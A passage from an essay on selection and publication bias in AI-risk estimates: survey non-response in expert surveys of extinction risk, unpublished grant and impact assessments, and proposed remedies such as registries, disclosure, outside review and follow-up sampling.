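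Her first argument is weaker than it looks, because people who have begun a survey that pays $50 have a good reason to finish it. It also doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who left before answering anything. Grace counted them separately and found that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, which was 492 people in 2023. If all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% among everyone who opened the survey would fall from 57.8% to 49%. This worst case is unlikely, since only the third page mentioned extinction and Grace expected that many had left by then. But this group alone was large enough to move the median.

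Most non-respondents never opened the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace took this to mean that opinion might account for about 10% of refusals, though she doubted it was that many. Suppose 10% of the 2023 non-respondents were sceptics who would have given less than 5%, and the rest were like the respondents. The share giving at least 5% would then be 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. The median would fall below 5% if such sceptics made up about 16% of non-respondents, and twelve replies are too few to tell whether the true share is closer to 10% or 16%.

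### What the subgroup test rules out

Grace's best evidence is a comparison within the sample. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the median for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

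People who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so the test makes it very hard to argue that the 5% median came from people who responded because they were worried. People from the AI safety community probably responded at a higher rate, as Grace concedes, but removing them does not change the result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the subject.

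The test removes enthusiasts from the sample, but it can't show how sceptics who refused to take part would have changed the result. A sceptic like Dietterich would be missing from the survey, and he has thought about the subject too much to belong in the subgroup anyway. The test also measures opinion and provides little evidence about the risk itself. People who have barely considered a question may write 5% to mean "small, but I don't know", as one reader of Grace's post suspected.

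AI Impacts has since published the 2024 wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The summary describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey. The response rate also seems to have fallen. Grace wrote that only a handful out of tens of thousands of non-respondents had used the link to explain why they declined. If there were at least 20,000 non-respondents, fewer than 8% of those invited took part, about half the 2023 rate. The same correlation between researchers' opinions and whether they responded would then cause roughly one and a half times as much error as in 2023.

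### A smaller survey that announced its subject

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, roughly 10%. Only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the survey, so item non-response was also much higher than in the Expert Survey. People learned from the consent form that they might read an excerpt from an "AI threat model", which revealed more of the subject than Grace's invitation did.

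Field found that 77% of respondents agreed with the mild statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This support is fairly strong, since by the odds formula a majority would still agree unless people who agree were more than three times as likely to take part as the rest.

His main explanation for the disagreement is less secure. Respondents who knew terms from the AI safety literature, such as "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on), were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But non-response could produce the same pattern. If sceptics who know the literature are tired of such surveys and delete the email, while people who don't know it respond regardless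 of their views, the well-informed respondents would be mostly worried ones, even if familiarity had no effect on concern. Field acknowledged that sceptics may have been less inclined to respond, and tried to limit the problem by reporting results for academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately. That doesn't help if sceptics are missing from each group. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from the fellowship programme in which he did the study.

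### How different a self-selected group can be

Non-response could plausibly change a survey's result by a factor of two or three when people choose to take part because of the topic, though a change that large may be implausible when the invitation hides the topic. The Harvard event in March 2026 was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered the original question.

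Non-response among attendees can't explain the gap between the audience's mean estimate and the researchers' figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* bases the audience's 50.5% on the 89 people, out of about 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after the event. Even if everyone else had put the risk at zero, the mean for the whole audience would have been about 25%, still well above the researchers' figure.

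The answer ranges and the progress of AI between the two surveys may explain part of the 34-point gap. Most of the audience weren't AI researchers, and the event's question required them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. So the gap can't be used to measure self-selection.

Another question from the event allows a cleaner comparison because two other surveys used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If self-selection explains the whole difference from the voters, people who agreed were nearly six times as likely to be in the sample as people who didn't. For the undergraduates, the factor is about 20. Opinions may have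 changed between the surveys, so the true factors could be much smaller, but they could still be well above the 1.5 that Christiano thought reasonable for a survey with a vague invitation.

### Which safeguards work for safety researchers

A survey of AI safety researchers is in some ways closer to the Harvard event than to the Expert Survey. A vague invitation won't hide the subject from people who work on it, and they often know the organisers and their views, as Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI did. Müller and Bostrom's high response rates at their own conferences suggest that personal connections bring in more answers. If those connections are mostly with people who agree with the organisers, the extra answers could make the bias worse.

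The subgroup test doesn't work for safety researchers either, because they have all thought about AI risk more than a little. Organisers could instead compare respondents who know them with respondents who don't. Similar answers would be some evidence that personal ties don't explain the result, but again wouldn't show what the people who refused think.

Payment and reminders can still help. Randomly assigning different versions of a question is less practical, because three versions in a survey the size of the Summit's would leave about 20 answers to each.

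Comparing respondents with non-respondents should work better for a survey that invites a fixed list of safety researchers than it did for the Expert Survey. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States and left the results unweighted because no definitive figures exist for the whole population of AI experts. A fixed list avoids this problem because the organiser can look up everyone on it. Many safety researchers have also stated their views on risk in public. For those researchers, the organiser could compare the opinions of respondents and non-respondents directly instead of relying on their jobs and citations.

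Following up with non-respondents is also more practical when there are few of them. Bensinger had 73, while the Expert Survey had more than 15,000. If 30 of the 73 had answered after a personal request, the worst-case range for the mean would have narrowed from 62 percentage points to 37. The median would also have had limits, the 16th lowest and the 16th highest of the 74 answers.

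## Ways to find missing estimates and keep more from going missing

One way to find unpublished studies is to search for other records of them. The economists Bergman and Chowanajin did this for randomised trials of cheap programmes that text or phone parents about their children's schooling. They searched six trial registries, 16 funders' grant databases, and the records of research labs and evidence clearinghouses. They also read the acknowledgements in published papers to find more funders, and emailed researchers. They found 82 trials, 24 of which had no paper or report. They found sample sizes for 21 of those 24 but never saw the results of any.

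A sample size is useful because it roughly predicts how precise a trial's result will be. Together with the spread of effects across trials, it gives the chance that an unwritten trial would have found something statistically significant. Bergman and Chowanajin then looked for the write-up rates that best explained which trials had papers and what those papers reported. For a trial of a given precision:

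chance of write-up = (chance of an insignificant result × write-up rate for insignificant results) + (chance of a significant result × write-up rate for significant results)

If the trials that were never written up are mostly small and would probably have found nothing significant, the estimated share of insignificant results that get written up falls. The table gives average effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

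| Outcome | Write-up rate, insignificant / significant | Simple average of written results | Weighted for precision | Corrected using written trials only | Corrected using unwritten trials too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 75% / 87% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grades | 72% / 99% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Attendance | 74% / 99% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Enrolment | 60% / 99% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

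Most of the drop from the simple average comes from giving less weight to noisy trials, before any correction for missing ones. For attendance, the final correction slightly raises the estimate. Attributing the whole difference between the simple averages and the final figures to unpublished trials would therefore exaggerate their effect.

The grades row shows what the search added. When applied only to written trials, the standard correction implied that an insignificant result was 6% as likely to be written up as a significant one. Adding two unwritten trials raised that to 72% and the corrected effect from 0.04 to 0.07. Knowing that the two trials existed helped a great deal, even without their results. But it is a little worrying that two trials could matter so much, especially since the search had found five unwritten trials of grades and the estimate used only two.

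The method assumes that researchers are as likely to write up a significantly harmful result as a significantly helpful one. That assumption may be reasonable for studies of text messages to parents, but for AI safety it would rule out one of the main worries, which is that people withhold estimates in which the work raises risk.

### What a search in AI safety could use

The closest equivalent to a list of trials is a list of grant applications. Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, and several platforms publish proposals. These lists show that someone wanted or received money for a project, but not whether anyone estimated how much it would reduce risk.

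Funders' internal scores are closer to what a search for missing estimates would need. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, each recommender specifies how valuable further money would be for every application. An algorithm then turns these "marginal value functions" into recommended grants. The scores cover rejected projects too and are comparable within a round. If the fund published them with the names removed, outsiders could compare the scores of funded projects with those of all applicants.

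Counts alone would also help, because the limits on publication bias can be calculated from just the share of estimates that are public. The Long-Term Future Fund's report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, gives enough figures to work out such a share for the projects it assessed. The fund paid 327 grants and accepted half of the applications that it didn't reject at first sight, so it must have rejected about 327 more after proper consideration. 52 of the grantees asked for no public report, which leaves public reports on roughly 275 of 650 assessed projects, or 42%. In the earlier worked example, where the median of all the estimates was 1 basis point, publishing only the top 42% would give a median of 6.4 basis points. Publishing only the top estimates is the worst case, and a fund comes close to it if it approves the applications it rates highest and reports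 only on those.

Nobody keeps a list of commissioned reports, so a searcher would have to ask consultancies, read the acknowledgements in forum posts, and email the organisations in the field. Hazem counts about 113 organisations, so the emails would take a few days. The replies would be incomplete, as were those Bergman and Chowanajin received.

Searchers would still lack a register, so they couldn't tell whether ten unpublished estimates were most of the total or a small part. They would also lack a common unit. Bergman and Chowanajin could convert every test score to standard deviations, but there is no accepted way to convert viewer-minutes or QARYs to basis points. AI safety estimates also have no sample size from which to predict their precision.

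### Registering an estimate in advance

A trial registry works because the trial happens after registration. An analyst using existing data could calculate an estimate before registering the plan, and no outsider would know. Registration therefore suits estimates that depend on data nobody has yet, such as a survey of a training programme's future graduates. It can also commit the analyst to a unit and a comparison in advance. In the earlier example of ten organisations and three units, committing to one unit would cut an average organisation's chance of truthfully claiming a top-three place from 66% to 30%.

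Registration doesn't guarantee a report. Each of the 24 parent trials that weren't written up was mentioned in a registry, a grant record or an author's reply.

Nobody in AI safety seems to have registered a risk-reduction estimate before making it. Longview has done something similar in private by forecasting what some of its grantees would achieve. Townsend evaluated Longview's fund in 2023 for Giving What We Can and found that these forecasts were optional and that Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. If successful projects are more likely to be renewed, the checked forecasts will make Longview's judgement look better than it is. Townsend checked the forecasts for one older grant against public information and found that the grantee had met or beaten them.

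### Agreeing to publish whatever the result

An organisation's contract with its evaluator could require the estimate to be published by a fixed date. If everyone kept to such contracts, all the estimates they covered would be published, so the covariance between an estimate and its chance of publication would be zero for that group.

Organisations asked to sign a contract to publish before they see a result might sign only if they expect a good one. Suppose half of all organisations expect a good result, half expect a bad one, and 80% of each group are right. If only the optimists sign, 80% of the published results will be good, although the true share is 50%. That is still better than letting everyone see their results first and publish only the good ones. A funder could prevent this selection by requiring every applicant to sign.

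The grant platform grantmaking.ai has come closest to promising full publication, though of applications and reviews, not impact estimates. In April 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* promised to make everything in its first round public. By late June, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* described applications as "mostly public", with some sensitive details kept private. Funders could ask for access to private comments by reviewers and other funders, so general readers again can't see all the criticism.

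The platform has still published a good deal. In August, Manifund's page for the round listed 18 paid grants worth $557,800 and eight pending offers worth $239,650. For eight of these 26, comments on the page name the reviewers or link to their recommendations. Grantees also commit to brief public updates every quarter, whether or not the work goes well. These updates will be worth watching because readers will be able to tell when one is missing.

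Publishing reviews early can also influence later ones. A commenter worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's first opinion privately. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other, but decided against it for this round. Showing scores immediately makes an information cascade more likely. Publishing them after everyone has submitted would avoid this, with a short delay.

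Lightcone Commons, a funding platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, gives interested funders all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. The platform's launch post invites people who give away at least $100,000 a year, so smaller donors would have to rely on what Lightcone chooses to publish.

### Saying who paid and who read the draft

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures, and several evaluators already do it. Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the fund he was evaluating, had written its public reports, and belonged to the same legal entity as Longview's fund. He also named three outside reviewers of his draft. Two worked for Founders Pledge, and Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate Founders Pledge's own fund in the same area next. Without the names, readers could not take that connection into account.

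Disclosing conflicts of interest lets someone find out later how much to discount the affected estimates, though a disclosure alone doesn't tell a reader that. Xie and Zhou could compare sponsored drug analyses with others because thousands of papers had named their sponsors. If AI safety evaluators name their sponsors now, somebody may be able to make the same comparison in ten years.

A list of reviewers is also less informative than a list of the changes they asked for. In the YouTube study, Abramovitch and Austin described some creators' corrections, so readers could see that these had lowered the creators' own scores.

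### Letting an outsider read the files

An organisation that can't publish its reasoning can show it to someone who will report on it. Townsend's evaluation is the best example in this field. Longview showed him some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, along with its internal procedures and its list of advisers. Without this access, he could not have found that the public reports left out the case against grants.

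He also acknowledged the limits. Longview had anonymised some key considerations and redacted the calculation behind one grant's size. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, and only part of that time went into the evaluation itself. For one technical grant, he could follow the argument but had to take most of its premises on trust.

Six files are a small sample even if an inspector picks them at random. If all six are sound, up to 39% of the remaining files could still have a serious fault, at the 95% confidence level. With 30 sound files, the limit falls to about 10%. To measure selective publication, an inspector would need a complete list of finished assessments, including those of rejected projects, and would draw a random sample from it. The inspector could then report how many assessments were favourable and how many were public, without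 naming any applicant.

### Forecasts with a date attached

The company FutureSearch has left a record that people can check of its AI-generated forecasts for 18 funding proposals. For each proposal, it forecast the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly recorded action that relied on the project's new work. It made separate forecasts for a donor giving none, part, or all of the money requested.

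| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Nothing | Part | All | Full request | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US back its campaign | 39% | 54% | 70% | $1,000,000 | 3.1 points |
| Token taxes | An official government document or proceeding cites its policy memo | 41% | 52% | 62% | $370,000 | 5.7 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 20% | 26% | $50,000 | 20 points |
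| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its research as a basis for action | 12% | 15% | 21% | $2,900,000 | 0.3 points |

FutureSearch sorted its full list by the estimated gain from funding each request in full, which put ControlAI first and AI Safety Camp joint twelfth. Dividing that gain by cost would put AI Safety Camp first. FutureSearch warned that its order was not a ranking of merit, because the outcomes and the amounts requested differ.

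The gain also depends on the threshold FutureSearch chose. The journalism project that went from 78% to 81% had to be cited in two official proceedings, and from that baseline a donation could add at most 22 points. If the threshold had been ten citations, the gain for the same project might have been quite different.

At the end of 2028, anyone will be able to see how each project turned out with the funding it actually received. Donors want to know what difference a donation makes, and they won't be able to observe that. The total number of successes won't be much help either. The forecasts imply about 5.9 successes out of 18 if the donor gives nothing and 8.5 if the donor meets every request, but chance alone would typically move the total by nearly two, even if the projects succeed or fail independently. A useful test would need many more forecasts, or funders willing to choose at random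 between equally good proposals.

FutureSearch also created a new filter by leaving out proposals that didn't suit its question, such as the community space Mox and the show Doom Debates. This was reasonable, since outside citations may be a poor measure of what those projects do. But a donor who uses the list will see many policy and research groups and hardly any community or awareness projects, and may not realise that FutureSearch never assessed the projects it left out.

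### Surveys

A survey organiser can prevent much of the uncertainty by publishing how many people were on the list, how many opened the survey, how many answered each question and how many agreed to publication. Publishing the names on the list would allow better checks, but in a field this small it could reveal who gave which answer. Counts for each employer or type of work are a sensible compromise, as long as the groups aren't tiny.

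Organisers can also follow up a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose 60 of 150 invited people answer, with a mean risk estimate of 30%. The organiser picks 20 of the other 90 at random and persuades 15 to reply, and their mean is 18%. The estimate for everyone is then:

(0.4 × 30%) + (0.6 × 18%) = 22.8%

The five who still refuse represent a quarter of the non-respondents, or 15% of the whole list. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case range for the mean is now 15 percentage points wide instead of 60. If only two of the 20 had replied, about the rate Müller and Bostrom got, the range would still be 54 points wide. Pursuing 20 people persistently is therefore better than sending all 90 another reminder.

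Survey designers should ask for consent to publish answers before asking the questions, because someone who has just typed 90% may hesitate to let others see it. Asking first won't remove this bias completely, because most safety researchers already know roughly what they would say. It is safer to count everyone's answers and let people choose only whether to be named, as Saeri and colleagues did.

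### What these measures cost

People can be less honest in assessments they expect to be published. Longview's staff wrote down the case against their own grants in files they expected few people to read. If they had to publish those files, they might write less, and the fund's decisions could get worse. A funder could ask applicants to let it publish its assessment if it turns them down, but confident applicants would probably agree more often, which would add another filter on which assessments get published.

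Publishing unreliable estimates can also harm good organisations. AI Safety Camp's converted score fell almost ninefold in one comment thread, and a contract might have required publication of either figure. The first organisations to publish everything would take most of the risk, since donors would see their disappointing results but not those of other organisations. It would help to publish each estimate with its range and the organisation's reply, and to start with several organisations at once.

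Some secrecy is justified, but organizations can still tell readers how much they are withholding. The Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that 52 grantees asked for no public report and that they received $1.41 million in total, about 12% of what the fund paid out.

Evaluators' time may be the hardest resource to find. At ten researcher-days each, examining 113 organisations would take one person about five years. Lightcone Commons pays its evaluators 2% of the money that donors allocate through them. On a $20 million round, that would be about $400,000, which could pay for a lot of careful work. But an evaluator who convinces donors that nothing in the round deserves their money earns nothing, so the arrangement is better suited to comparing projects than to judging whether any of them are worth funding.

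A register that left out the results would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could list each finished estimate's date, subject, unit and sponsor, and whether the result is public. Each entry would take a few minutes to write and wouldn't publish an unfair number about any organisation. People with something to hide could leave their estimates out, so the register would work best if large funders required entries. Even an incomplete register would give outsiders a minimum count of the missing estimates and someone to ask about each one.

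### Questions to ask about a published estimate

- Who asked for it, who paid, and who commented on the draft?
- Did the author choose the unit and the comparison before seeing the result?
- Would the author have published a result ten times worse, or one in which the work raised the risk?
- How many similar estimates have the same people finished, and where are the others?
- Which input changes the answer most, and where did it come from?
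- If the estimate uses a survey, how many people did the organisers invite, and how many of their answers are missing?
- What could happen by a stated date that would show the estimate to be wrong?
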